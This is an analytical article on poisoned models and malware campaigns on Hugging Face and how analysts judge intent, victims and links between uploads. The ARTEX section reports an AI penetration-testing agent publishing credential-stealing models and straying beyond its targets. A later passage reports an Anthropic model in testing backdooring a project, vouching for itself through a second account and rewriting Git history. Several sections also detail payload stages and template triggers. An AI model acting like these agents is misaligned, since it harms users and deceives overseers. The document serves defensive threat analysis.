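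For goober2 and its relatives, the warnings, the unpolished code and the silent server point slightly towards an experimenter, though none of them would be surprising from a criminal who was still learning.

### nullifAI

ReversingLabs found a technique it named nullifAI in two Hugging Face models. It reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within a day. They came from two accounts, glockr1 and who-r-u0000, and each model contained a reverse shell with versions for different operating systems. ReversingLabs called the shell "typical". Stock code of this kind is easy to find, so its appearance in both models is weak evidence that one person made them.

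The packaging was more unusual. PyTorch expects a ZIP archive, but these models were 7z archives, which PyTorch's normal loading function can't open. A user who followed the usual instructions would have received an error before the payload ran. To be infected, they would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle separately, and neither repository imitated a well-known model that might have made the extra steps seem worthwhile.

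The pickle inside the archive was damaged just after the payload, but the payload would still have run for anyone who got as far as loading the pickle. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless broken file of its own, which wrote a line of text to disk before producing an error.

Because the uploads had no lure, ReversingLabs thought they looked "more like a proof-of-concept model for testing a novel attack method". This is a reasonable inference about how the uploads were used, since someone testing whether a scanner can be fooled needs only to upload a file and look at the badge. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV found no problem, and Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle.

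But a criminal who plans to spread poisoned models has the same reason as a researcher to try the scanners first, and would sensibly leave out the lure until the method worked. The damaged pickle doesn't help to tell the two apart, since the uploader may have broken it on purpose to confuse scanners or by mistake.

What happened afterwards is more informative, and it counts slightly against the uploader being a researcher. Help Net Security worked out from screenshots that the models had been online for more than eight months. A bug hunter who found that the scanner missed broken pickles could have reported the flaw, perhaps for a reward, but Hugging Face fixed it only after ReversingLabs got in touch. The uploader may have lost interest, though, or never understood why the scan came back clean. ReversingLabs doesn't say whether the server the payload connected to still responded, which would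 have helped show whether anybody was waiting for victims.

Help Net Security also noticed that the name of one model, ballr7, resembles the names of models JFrog had found the year before. The uploader could be the same person, or someone who had read about the earlier models and imitated their names.

The same ReversingLabs article also introduces its list of indicators of compromise as the product of an investigation into "this software supply chain campaign". The list contains two repositories, four file fingerprints and one server address. Two repositories tied to one address might count as linked activity, but OASIS's definition of a campaign also requires targets. ReversingLabs identifies none and describes uploads that were poorly suited to reaching any. "Campaign" is probably standard wording for such lists. The wording matters because defenders often copy the list into their own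 systems without the article's judgement that this was probably a test.

News coverage showed the same confusion. heise online wrote that malicious actors had infiltrated Hugging Face, then said in the next paragraph that the model looked like a proof of concept.

### Rapid7's VShell files

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes a payload that went further than a reverse shell. The date on the article, 7 July 2026, is when it was last updated. Rapid7's blog index lists it between weekly posts dated 27 June and 3 July 2025, so Rapid7 first published it around the end of June 2025. An analyst who took the 2026 date as the publication date would mistake a year-old case for a new wave of attacks. Rapid7 doesn't say when the files appeared on the hub.

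One account had uploaded several PyTorch files, including `ws.pth`, `wsc.pth` and `kcp.pth`. Rapid7 found that loading one of them ran a system command that downloaded a script and executed it without saving it to disk. The script checked the machine's processor type, downloaded a matching program, made it executable and ran it. `ws.pth` and `kcp.pth` got their script from an outside server, while `wsc.pth` contained similar instructions itself and downloaded the program from the same Hugging Face repository.

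The program was a beacon, which connects to a command server and waits for instructions. Its settings showed that it was made with VShell, a toolkit for controlling other people's computers. VShell works on Windows, Linux and Macs. It can run commands, transfer files, and operate entirely in memory, which leaves less for an investigator to find. Rapid7 followed the beacon's connection to a VShell page behind Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that lets a machine receive connections without revealing its address.

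Rapid7 describes the uploader as a malicious actor throughout its article. The payload justifies more suspicion than those in the earlier cases, because someone had built a beacon, run a command server and set up several ways to deliver the program. But the article's main reasons don't settle whether the uploader was malicious.

VShell's developer made it for red teams, but criminals and spies later began using it. Rapid7 says its users include UNC5174, a group that researchers suspect of working for the Chinese state. The developer has withdrawn the source code, but copies and altered versions still circulate. An analyst who finds VShell can therefore learn what the operator could do but little about who the operator was, since a penetration tester, a student and a spy could all have the same copy.

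Rapid7 also says that the operator used Cloudflare Tunnel to avoid identification and get past network controls. That is a common reason to use it, but the tunnel is also a convenient way to make a home computer reachable for an experiment. Two of the files contained the unconcealed address of the server they downloaded from, which an operator determined to stay hidden would probably have concealed too.

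None of this came with a convincing lure. Two of the model files were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. The names look like labels for connection types, since VShell can communicate over the WebSocket protocol and "kcp" also appears as a setting in one of the download addresses. Someone comparing methods might label files this way.

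The missing lure does not prove that the files were a test, however. Some online services load any model a user asks for, so an attacker could give one the address of a tiny poisoned file without needing to make it attractive to a person. The files could also have been part of an intrusion that began elsewhere and used the hub to store the beacon. Rapid7 reports neither scenario, and it gives no download count or victims. This objection applies less to nullifAI, because a service that used PyTorch's normal loader would have rejected the 7z archive.

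Information Security Buzz reports on another case found by ReversingLabs, in which attackers published three packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, under names that suggested official tools for Alibaba's AI services. The packages had no real function except to install an infostealer, which was hidden in a PyTorch model in much the same way as the payloads in the cases above. Here, though, the false names and the infostealer show that the attackers hoped to steal data from people looking for Alibaba's AI tools.

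### When the uploader claims to be a researcher

Sometimes the person behind a payload comes forward and says it was research. The best-known example in machine learning is the torchtriton package of December 2022, which involved PyTorch, not a model hub.

PyTorch's nightly build, an experimental version with the newest features, depended at the time on a helper package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Someone registered a package with the same name on PyPI. When a user installed the nightly build, Python's installation tool checked both places and gave priority to PyPI, so it installed the stranger's package. Security specialists call this dependency confusion.

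PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December and warned anyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux since Christmas Day. The stable version was not affected. According to SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency*, people had downloaded the false package more than 2,300 times. The number of victims was probably lower, because the malicious program ran only when code imported the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default.

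The uploader wrote on the package's PyPI page that it was "not the real torchtriton package" and was there to discover dependency confusion, as a user reported in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. In a second notice, on the domain that received the data, the uploader said the script collected only basic details, such as the machine's name and current folder, to identify vulnerable companies. The uploader promised to delete the data after reporting the problem.

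PyTorch's analysis of the program contradicts the second notice. Besides the basic details, the program collected environment variables, the system's list of accounts, the user's Git settings, the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped only files of about 100 kilobytes or more.

On 1 January, the uploader apologised in a statement that SC Media reproduces. They said they had collected more than the machine's name, username and folder because those alone had often not been enough to identify victims in earlier investigations. They also said they had reported the flaw to Facebook on 29 December and to other companies through HackerOne, a site that handles such reports. They said they had since deleted the data, and argued that a thief would have sold it instead.

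Security specialists disagreed about how to judge this. Yotam Perkal of Rezilion accepted that it was not malicious, because the uploader had reported the problem before it became public, but thought it crossed an ethical line. Tzachi Zornstain of Checkmarx replied, in effect, that calling oneself a researcher doesn't permit anyone to take SSH keys. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* notes that some experts called PyTorch's warning a false alarm, and that other attackers have also posed as misunderstood researchers. Paul Ducklin of Sophos objected to "false alarm" because the program had deliberately taken people's data and sent it in a form that anyone who recorded the traffic could easily decode.

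The reports of 29 December are the uploader's best evidence. If they exist, Facebook and HackerOne hold dated copies that the uploader couldn't have invented after being caught. SC Media and Dark Reading repeat the claim without saying that either company confirmed it. The explanation for the extra data is weaker, because although a user's Git settings often contain a name and e-mail address that would help to identify an employer, private keys and a thousand personal files go far beyond that. The promise to delete the data can't be checked.

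The dispute made little practical difference to the people affected. Ducklin advised nightly users to consider replacing their SSH keys even if they found no clear sign of compromise, because they had only a stranger's word that nobody else had a copy.

The same tests apply to a poisoned model. A research claim deserves more weight if the uploader made it before anyone found the file, if someone else holds a dated record of the claim, and if the code does no more than the uploader said. The star23 models meet only part of this standard. Their page carried a "for research use" label, but neither JFrog nor Zhao and colleagues mention a bug report, a named researcher or anyone who later claimed the work, and the code gave someone else control of the user's machine.

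## Looking for victims

Reading the code shows what it could do to a machine, but not whether it ever ran on one. To find that out, an analyst has to look outside the file for signs that the uploader was trying to reach real people and that any of them were harmed. An attacker can target thousands of people and infect none, and an uploader can harm people while claiming to do research, as torchtriton's did by taking files from strangers' machines.

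### From a lure to a victim's own report

Analysts can find several kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible lure | The uploader wanted people to load the file | Researchers imitate popular models too |
| Downloads | Someone or something requested the files | Scripts and automatic systems make many of the requests |
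| User complaints | Somebody noticed the upload | They may only have read a scanner's warning |
| Connections to the command server | The payload ran somewhere | The machine may belong to a researcher |
| Stolen data | The payload ran and sent something back | The data may come from the attacker's own test |
| Money received | Machines worked for the attacker, or somebody paid | Other attacks may use the same wallet |
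| A victim's own report | Who lost what, and when | The victim may have missed something or may play it down |

A lure is the easiest evidence to find, because it is on the repository's page. Peles, a researcher at JFrog, reported in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* that a model called dtonala/DeepSeek-R2 installed a program for mining cryptocurrency. The company DeepSeek had a popular model called R1, so the name was a good lure. Peles warned that enthusiastic users "may fall victim". That is a reasonable prediction from the name, but it isn't evidence that anyone had loaded the file. A careful user might have noticed that it was a PyTorch file, whereas DeepSeek publishes its models in safetensors.

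A complaint is stronger evidence if it describes something that happened on the person's own machine, such as a graphics card that was busy for no reason. Nobody has reported that the complaints about the star23 models included such a description.

Connections to a command server are better evidence, but outsiders can rarely see them. The company that hosts the server can, and so can a victim's employer if it keeps network logs. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a fake Qwen2 model whose payload opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The finder reported the model to Hugging Face and the server to Amazon, which was much better placed to learn who had connected.

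Even a complete list of connections has to be checked for machines that don't belong to victims. The decoy machine that JFrog connected to the star23 server would have looked like a victim, and so would the test machines of any security firm that runs suspicious models to see what they do.

Usually only the victim can say what damage an attack did. In July 2026 Hugging Face published an account of a break-in to its systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company reported that the attacker had stolen cloud and other internal credentials, which an outsider couldn't have established. The company also used AI to reconstruct the intrusion, after the leading models it tried first refused to help with malware analysis.

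That victim was the hub itself, which had its own security staff. Someone whose computer mined cryptocurrency for an attacker one evening may never notice, and is unlikely to publish a report. A lack of victims' reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed, especially when a payload hides itself.

### How Hugging Face counts downloads

The download count is a less direct measure of victims than it looks, though analysts and journalists often begin with it because anyone can see it on the model's page.

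Downloading a large model can mean requesting many files. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub avoids counting one download many times by counting only requests for certain files, called query files. The hub's servers do the counting, and the user's machine sends no extra information.

The usual query file is a settings file such as `config.json`, according to one participant in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum. For GGUF models, the hub counts downloads of the GGUF files instead.

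When a poisoned model uses the remote-code option, the hub can count a download even if the user refuses to run the code, because the loading library fetches the settings file before it warns the user about custom code. A repository can also collect downloads without containing a model, since a settings file is enough.

The download count doesn't show how many people downloaded a model either. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the company's download figures are not "deduplicated by user". One server that fetches a fresh copy every night adds about 30 downloads a month, and a team whose automatic tests fetch the model after every code change could add hundreds. Someone who copies an entire GGUF repository may be counted several times, because these repositories often hold the same model in different sizes.

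Hugging Face has added to its own download counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model showed about 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at the page. A reply, apparently from the company's staff, explained that the website's service for trying out models loaded them as a user would, which raised the count. The person replying offered to see whether the company could exclude those requests, so this may no longer happen.

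The count can also be too low. It misses programs that fetch the weights without the query file and people who get the model from a colleague or another site. All-time totals can even fall from one day to the next, as a user who recorded them daily for popular models reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. An analyst who quotes a count should therefore note the date.

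Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download. Several people in an office may share an address, so this method can count them as one. Criminals who used the hub as a file store often put their malware in dataset repositories, so the download counts for that malware aren't comparable with those for poisoned models.

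Publishers on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can buy anonymised logs of individual requests and use them to estimate how many separate users downloaded a model. An outside analyst can't get these logs for a criminal's repository, so in most cases only Hugging Face could make the estimate.

A poisoned model can have far more downloads than infections. Suppose it has 10,000 downloads, the only figure outsiders can see. The attacker's script made 7,000 of them, and the other 3,000 came from 500 machines that each fetched the model six times. If one in ten of those machines had the remote-code option turned on, the payload ran on 50 machines.

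Small download counts are no easier to interpret. The fake Qwen2 model that halaali198 reported had 108 downloads in three days. It contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle, and every scanner on the hub had either found no problem or not finished. The downloads could have come from dozens of people, or mostly from programs that automatically collect new uploads. halaali198 does not mention anyone who loaded the model.

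### How downloads become victims

Writers often drop these distinctions when they turn a technical report into a headline. Fadilpašić wrote in TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that criminals had distributed an infostealer "to more than 240,000 computers". The number came from the download count of the fake Privacy Filter, which HiddenLayer itself thought was artificially inflated. Downloading the repository alone also did not infect a computer.

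Researchers also count downloads as victims. The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads of the five malicious GGUF models, as the post explains. Most were of the two Mir2k models, and ThreatRoundup points out that copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the altered template. The total rose after Düzgün published, reaching 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models, according to 黃. Some of the extra downloads were presumably by security analysts who had read the post.

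Security writers use "victim" for a role in an attack as well as for a real person, which adds to the confusion. TechRadar describes how "victims" of the fake game cheats moved from one page to the next and ended up with an infostealer. This explains what would happen to someone who followed the instructions, but not how many people did.

A reader can usually tell what a figure counts by checking where it came from. If it matches the counter on the repository's page, it counts requests, even if the headline describes it differently.

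### The Qwen2 mining campaign

Among cases with a working payload and no sign of deliberately inflated downloads, the fake Qwen2 models that Pluto Security investigated in autumn 2026 had the most downloads. Pluto also found better evidence than download counts. Antipov reports that the campaign began in September, came in two waves and used 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts.

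The attacker presented the uploads as tiny versions of Qwen2 for testing. The intended victims were people who ran models on GPU servers with Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for managing models on such machines. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in either program:

1. The server's operator chose one of the tiny models and allowed remote code.
2. The loading library fetched the repository's Python files and ran them before it loaded any weights.
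3. The attacker's script installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as an ordinary Linux system process.
4. The script removed any miners that other criminals had installed, so that they wouldn't compete for the GPUs.
5. If someone stopped the miner, it started again automatically.

Some versions also opened a reverse shell, which gave the attacker access to the machine for other purposes.

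Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the accounts involved. Within days, 19 new repositories appeared. If the total of 31 repositories covers both waves, the first had 12. The attacker later published a version with a script that could break out of its container and take over the host server.

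The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. One of them, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, accounted for 28,412 by 28 October, leaving about 4,000 for the other 30. qwen2-tiny contained no model, only the script that installed the miner. Hugging Face's automatic checks flagged nothing, and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but didn't detect what the Python code was doing.

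Pluto warned that the download figure was not the number of infected servers, and the missing weights are another reason for caution. A server that couldn't load the model might have retried repeatedly, adding a download each time. This is a guess, but it would explain why a repository with missing weights had so many downloads. The attacker could also have inflated the count, although Antipov mentions no sign of it.

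The attacker's earnings are much stronger evidence of victims. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The miner earns money only when it runs, so it must have run on some machines. In principle, some of these could have been the attacker's own or infected in some other way, but users infected through the downloads are the most likely source, given that there were 32,000 downloads and the same miner paid into the wallet.

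The sum also gives a rough idea of scale. If we assume a GPU earned two dollars a day, $5,000 would take one GPU 2,500 days to earn, or about 60 GPUs six weeks. Many more machines could have been involved if most mined only briefly, but the estimate still fits tens or hundreds of infected servers better than 28,000.

Pluto also saw nine of the machines, probably in a single computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop after about six minutes. It suggested that an administrator might have intervened. An attacker testing the miner on rented machines would have produced the same pattern, but nine machines seems like a lot for a six-minute test. If Pluto was right, the machines belonged to a real organisation that noticed the mining quickly, but nobody has identified the organisation.

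The $5,000 is the attacker's gain, and the victims may have lost much more. They paid for the electricity or GPU rental, and any who received a version with a reverse shell may also have lost data. Removing the miner wouldn't necessarily have removed the attacker's access, so Antipov passes on advice to check servers that loaded suspicious models with remote code allowed, and to replace any passwords and keys that were available on them.

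The case fits OASIS's definition of a campaign because it involved linked uploads over several weeks, a recognisable group of targets and an obvious aim. Pluto attributed it to a financially motivated, Chinese-speaking attacker but couldn't identify them. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy under the account htt0118 was still online.

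### An AI agent that infected its own machine

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found another set of malicious models whose payload worked and whose purpose looked criminal. This time the only known infection was on the machine used to make them.

According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models during a task in ARTEX. ARTEX automates penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. The user gives it a target, and a language model, in this case GPT-5.4, plans and carries out the attack. JFrog could not identify the person who set the task.

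A new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which imitated a small model from Meta's Llama family. The repository contained a credential stealer and no usable model. Its settings file pointed to the agent's Python code, so anyone who loaded the model with remote code allowed would have run that code. The agent had also put the same payload in two pickle files and added a chat template written to escape its sandbox. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block both by default, but some inference servers render templates without a sandbox.

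The program searched the environment variables for a token that would give access to Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers. It then used a Hugging Face write token in its own code to save the results as a new file in the attacker's repository, so it needed no command server.

The agent was testing the model, so the payload ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. It collected the agent's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks, and posted them to Hugging Face. JFrog learned from them that the same operation was running a phishing server and a pool of relays that sent its traffic through home internet connections.

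ARTEX's design made this accident easy. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* explains that the tool runs all its commands in a single container with full administrator rights, and keeps its keys and database password there too. The security firm NebuSec exploited this weakness with decoy systems, which took over ARTEX's container in 33 of 36 trials when ARTEX attacked them.

The agent, or its operator, continued after the leak. The account published nine malformed repositories that tested how software reads a tokenizer, the part of a model that splits up text. Five hours after the fake Llama model, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Its payload searched for particular model folders and the settings of certain databases, which suggested that it was meant for one platform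 for running models.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Two of them, lootrepo and loot, were for storing stolen data, and both were empty. The payload was supposed to save everything it stole on the hub itself, so a successful theft should have left a file there. In most cases an empty store would mean little, because infostealers normally send their data to a private server that researchers can't inspect.

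Some victims could still have gone unnoticed. A company that lets its servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it would have blocked the theft, even if the payload ran. The operator could also have moved the data before JFrog looked. But the models were online for less than a day, and probably nobody outside the operation loaded them.

| Evidence | Qwen2 mining models | ARTEX models |
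|---|---|---|
| Lure | Tiny test models for owners of GPU servers | Names resembling Llama and Mistral models |
| Downloads | More than 32,000 | No figure reported |
| Payload seen running | Nine machines mining together | The agent's own machine |
| Stolen data | None reported | The agent's own secrets; two empty stores |
| Money received | About $5,000 | None reported |
| Victim's own report | None | None |

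JFrog calls the ARTEX models a "malware campaign" in the title of its post. That label can be right even without a victim, because OASIS's definition doesn't require an attack to succeed. The uploads were also clearly linked, and the agent changed its method between them. The label is harder to justify on duration and targets, because the activity lasted a single day and nobody has named the platform that the Mistral fake seemed to be looking for.

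Intent is also less certain than the payload suggests. People use ARTEX for authorised tests, and some of the files left markers such as `EXECUTED_NOEXFIL`, apparently to record that code had run without sending anything out, as a tester might well do. But HeadTopics' *AI自動化攻撃ツールARTEXの逆襲、ハニーポットでAIエージェントが乗っ取られる* mentions an FBI warning and reports that criminals use ARTEX. An authorised tester would also have little excuse for publishing a credential stealer where any stranger could load it.

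The agent may have done things its operator never asked for. According to @IT, ARTEX went outside its assigned targets in six of NebuSec's 36 trials, sometimes by contacting real websites and cloud services. An operator who told it to attack one company might not have expected it to publish poisoned models on a public hub. In that case, the operator would be less responsible for the method, but hardly less responsible for the attack, unless the company had agreed to it.

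Calling the ARTEX models a "campaign" is therefore defensible, mainly because the leaked secrets tied them to a phishing server and other continuing activity. Without the leak, an analyst would have known only of one day's uploads from one account, with an unknown target, which is closer to an attempted attack. Reports that use the label should also mention JFrog's finding that no victim had reported back, because many readers will assume that a campaign has victims.

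A victim could still turn up. On an infected server, the payload would have tried to upload a file to Hugging Face on 24 November. Servers that only run models rarely upload files there, so a company that keeps network logs can search them for an upload on that date.

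## Linking uploads through accounts, histories and servers

A campaign consists of several linked acts, but analysts usually find one suspicious upload at a time. To learn whether it belongs to a campaign, they search for other uploads that share something with it, such as a server address, a piece of code or a set of followers. A shared feature is good evidence of a common operator only if unrelated uploaders rarely have it. For example, a shared private server is stronger evidence than a similar reverse shell, which many unconnected people have uploaded.

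### Servers and addresses

The address of the server that controls the malware is usually the best link between two uploads. Criminals copy each other's code, but they have a good reason to replace the address, since otherwise their victims' machines would connect to someone else's server. Two uploads with the same address therefore come from either one operator or a careless imitator who didn't change it.

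This reasoning works only if one customer controls the IP address. Hosting companies often put many websites behind a single address, and cloud providers reassign addresses when customers leave. Relay services such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which the operator of the VShell files used, can also make unrelated machines appear at the same address. A domain name is more informative because one customer registers it, but attackers also store malware on websites they have broken into, and those domains lead the analyst to another victim.

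Unrelated uploads can also seem linked because they use the same public service. Of the 42 phishing pages that Aikido found on Hugging Face, 25 sent stolen data through Telegram bots, 11 through Discord and six through online form services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. Anyone can create a Telegram bot, so two pages that use Telegram may be unrelated, but two that use the same bot are almost certainly related. The people behind the pages also prompted Hugging Face's AI website builder in six languages, which looks more like many separate criminals using a free tool than like one campaign.

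### Reused code

The simplest way to compare files is by fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If two files have the same SHA-256 fingerprint, they are almost certainly identical. A match doesn't show that the same person uploaded both, because anyone can download a file and publish it again.

Attackers can also avoid a fingerprint match by changing the file slightly, as in the Android campaign that produced a new build every 15 minutes. According to CNews' *Тысячи вариантов ворующего деньги трояна для Android раздавались с легальной платформы ИИ* (2026), the app that returned under the name Premium Club had new icons but the same malicious code. Comparing the code shows a connection that a list of fingerprints would miss.

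Shared code is weaker evidence that uploads are linked when many people have access to it, as with stock reverse shells and the VShell toolkit. Criminals also sell or rent infostealers, so two uploads with the same stealer may come from different customers.

Some attackers bundle legitimate software with their malware. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes an operation, named TrojanPony by the security firm AIR Security, that has spread fake add-ons for AI coding assistants since July 2026. The add-ons start a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which then loads a malicious file placed beside it. A search for the updater's fingerprint would find many innocent computers, so the malicious file is the useful one to search for.

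On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public repositories containing the TrojanPony malware. The shared malware tied them to the same operation, but twenty belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen.

### Accounts, likes and followers

Names are weak evidence because the uploader chooses them, so the resemblance that Help Net Security noticed between ballr7 and earlier models proves little. Different names don't prove different owners either, since ThreatRoundup reports that the ARTEX account changed its name between uploads.

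Creation dates help link accounts that someone made in one sitting, but an attacker can also prepare accounts long in advance, buy old ones or steal them. TechRadar reported that most accounts behind the fake game-cheat Spaces dated from the year before, but all the pages appeared on a single day, so the upload dates were more revealing than the ages of the accounts.

Likes and followers can connect uploading accounts that share no code. If the same hundred accounts like two obscure repositories within an hour, one person probably arranged it. But people who sell likes reuse their fake accounts for different customers, so the overlap may only show that two uploaders bought from the same seller. An analyst can still use the overlap to decide which accounts to examine next.

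### Commit histories

A repository's history shows what changed and in what order, which can reveal how an attack developed, but the uploader supplies some of the details. The js-logger-pack attackers apparently put a Polymarket executive's name on their commits, and an uploader who uses Git can also set a commit's date. The hub's own record of when a repository was created is more reliable.

An owner can also rewrite a repository's history. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model spent 34 hours during a test trying to put a backdoor into a real project. When challenged, the model used a second account to vouch for its work and rewrote the Git history. This would have misled anyone who took the second account for an independent reviewer or trusted the new history.

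An analyst who recorded a repository's original commit hashes can show that somebody later rewrote its history. Git calculates each commit's hash from its contents and the hash of the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one. Honest developers also rewrite histories, for example to remove a password they uploaded by mistake, so a rewrite doesn't prove guilt.

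### The fake Privacy Filter

HiddenLayer used most of these links in May 2026, when it investigated the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The real Privacy Filter is an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal information. The description that the attackers copied included a link to OpenAI's own document about the model. It departed from the original in telling users to copy the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux or a Mac. The attack had six stages:

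1. The copied description persuaded the user to run one of the scripts.
2. `loader.py` showed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a page on a public text-sharing site, using a function whose name suggested that it was checking the files.
3. The script passed the command to PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, in a hidden window. On Linux and Macs this step failed without any message.
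4. The command downloaded a second script from a domain whose name imitated a blockchain-data service.
5. The second script asked for administrator rights, told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain files and downloaded the final program. It started that program through a scheduled task that looked like part of Microsoft's Edge browser, then deleted the task.
6. The final program, the infostealer, also took screenshots and sent everything it had collected to another domain.

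The infostealer also looked for signs of a virtual machine and for analysts' tools. By the criteria that separate a demonstration from an attack, it was almost certainly an attack. A single repository doesn't establish a campaign, however, so HiddenLayer examined the accounts around it.

The repository had 244,000 downloads, and its 667 likes helped it reach the top of the trending list. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the accounts that liked it had names made up of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern.

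Real people have such names too, partly because some websites suggest them to new members. HiddenLayer gives no comparison figure for an ordinary repository, but even if a third of all Hugging Face users had names like these, we would expect about 220 of the 667 to have them, not 657. Someone almost certainly created or bought the accounts. The uploader had the obvious motive, but the names alone can't show who did it.

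Some of the same accounts followed another user, anthfu. That link was weak by itself, because sellers reuse fake accounts, but it led to much stronger evidence. HiddenLayer found six repositories under anthfu, all uploaded on 24 April, each with a `loader.py` that worked in nearly the same way. They were named as versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and five of the six names included "GGUF", as the name of a volunteer's conversion for home computers would.

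The anthfu loader had a different fingerprint from the one in the fake Privacy Filter, so a search for identical files would have missed it, but both loaders fetched their command from the same page on the text-sharing site. Whoever could edit that page could change what all seven repositories installed. An imitator who copied the loader without replacing the address would have let the original attacker control what every victim installed.

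The shared page does the most to establish a campaign. It connects seven uploads from two accounts over about two weeks, all aimed at people who wanted popular models. The fake likes add evidence of intent, since someone had tried to attract strangers. OASIS's definition doesn't require a known culprit, and these findings don't identify one.

HiddenLayer also found a possible connection to an attack outside Hugging Face. On 26 April, the domain from the fourth stage was distributing a different Windows program, which contacted a command server that the security firm Panther had already documented in an attack through npm, the JavaScript registry. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the npm package as trevlo and its malware as ValleyRAT, also known as Winos 4.0, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

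This link is less direct than the shared command page. One group may have used the domain for both programs, or two groups may have paid the same person to distribute their malware. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns "possibly linked" but also "likely part of a broader supply chain operation". The first phrase fits the evidence better. The seven Hugging Face repositories are a campaign even if the npm attack is unrelated.

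### Mir2k

Six months later, Düzgün found the Mir2k models while scanning all of Hugging Face and published the results through the project Malspark. In this case the main evidence came from changes within the repositories. According to ThreatRoundup, the account was new and had created 14 repositories on 22 November 2026. Two held "uncensored" language models in GGUF format, and the other 12 were empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release soon.

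Counting 14 malicious repositories would therefore be wrong, but the empty ones still matter because someone searching for a model on its release day might have found a Mir2k page already there. The account was also distributing malware, so it was more likely preparing further lures than reserving names for harmless reasons, as an enthusiast might.

Both models contained the same Windows program, hidden after the last tensor. In one file, Düzgün found about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that examined only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners use to recognise Windows software.

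The attacker then changed the chat templates, which control the text that a model receives:

| Stage | Hidden program | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| First upload | Present | Ordinary |
| First change, 26 November | Present | The model begins every answer with a command that extracts and starts the program, if the model file is in the expected download folder |
| Second change, 26 November | Present | The command searches the user's whole profile for the model file |

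The first version had no trigger to find, and the model would have behaved normally in tests. An examiner who compared the file's length with the end of its last tensor would have found the extra data, but a survey limited to templates would have passed both models on 25 November, the day before Düzgün's scan.

News reports disagree about the upload dates. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November, while a Japanese summary on HeadTopics gives 14 and 16 November. The creation date in ThreatRoundup fits the later pair. Düzgün's own summary dates the template changes to 26 November and describes the attack as "switched on days later". All the accounts agree on the order of events, which matters more for judging intent than the exact number of days between them.

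That order makes an accident very hard to believe. Someone had to attach the Windows program to the language model, and the later templates contained the one instruction that would extract and run it. The order also makes a late hijacking unlikely, because someone who stole the account on 26 November would have had to know about a program already hidden in both files.

The second template change is the best evidence that the attacker intended to target other people's computers. Searching the whole profile helps only if the attacker can't predict where the file is. A researcher demonstrating an attack on their own machine would know the location and could use a fixed folder.

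The reason for the delay is less clear. The attacker may have been trying to get past checks made at upload, or may not have finished the template. Because of the delay, copies downloaded before 26 November had nothing to start the program. By 27 November the two models had 1,946 downloads, but nobody has published how many came after the change.

The attacker's aims were clear from the program, called ollie. ThreatRoundup lists functions for stealing browser passwords, attacking two cryptocurrency wallets, recording keystrokes and webcam images, and mining cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted the program every ten minutes. One of its methods for gaining administrator rights didn't work, which suggests that the author was still developing it or hadn't tested it well.

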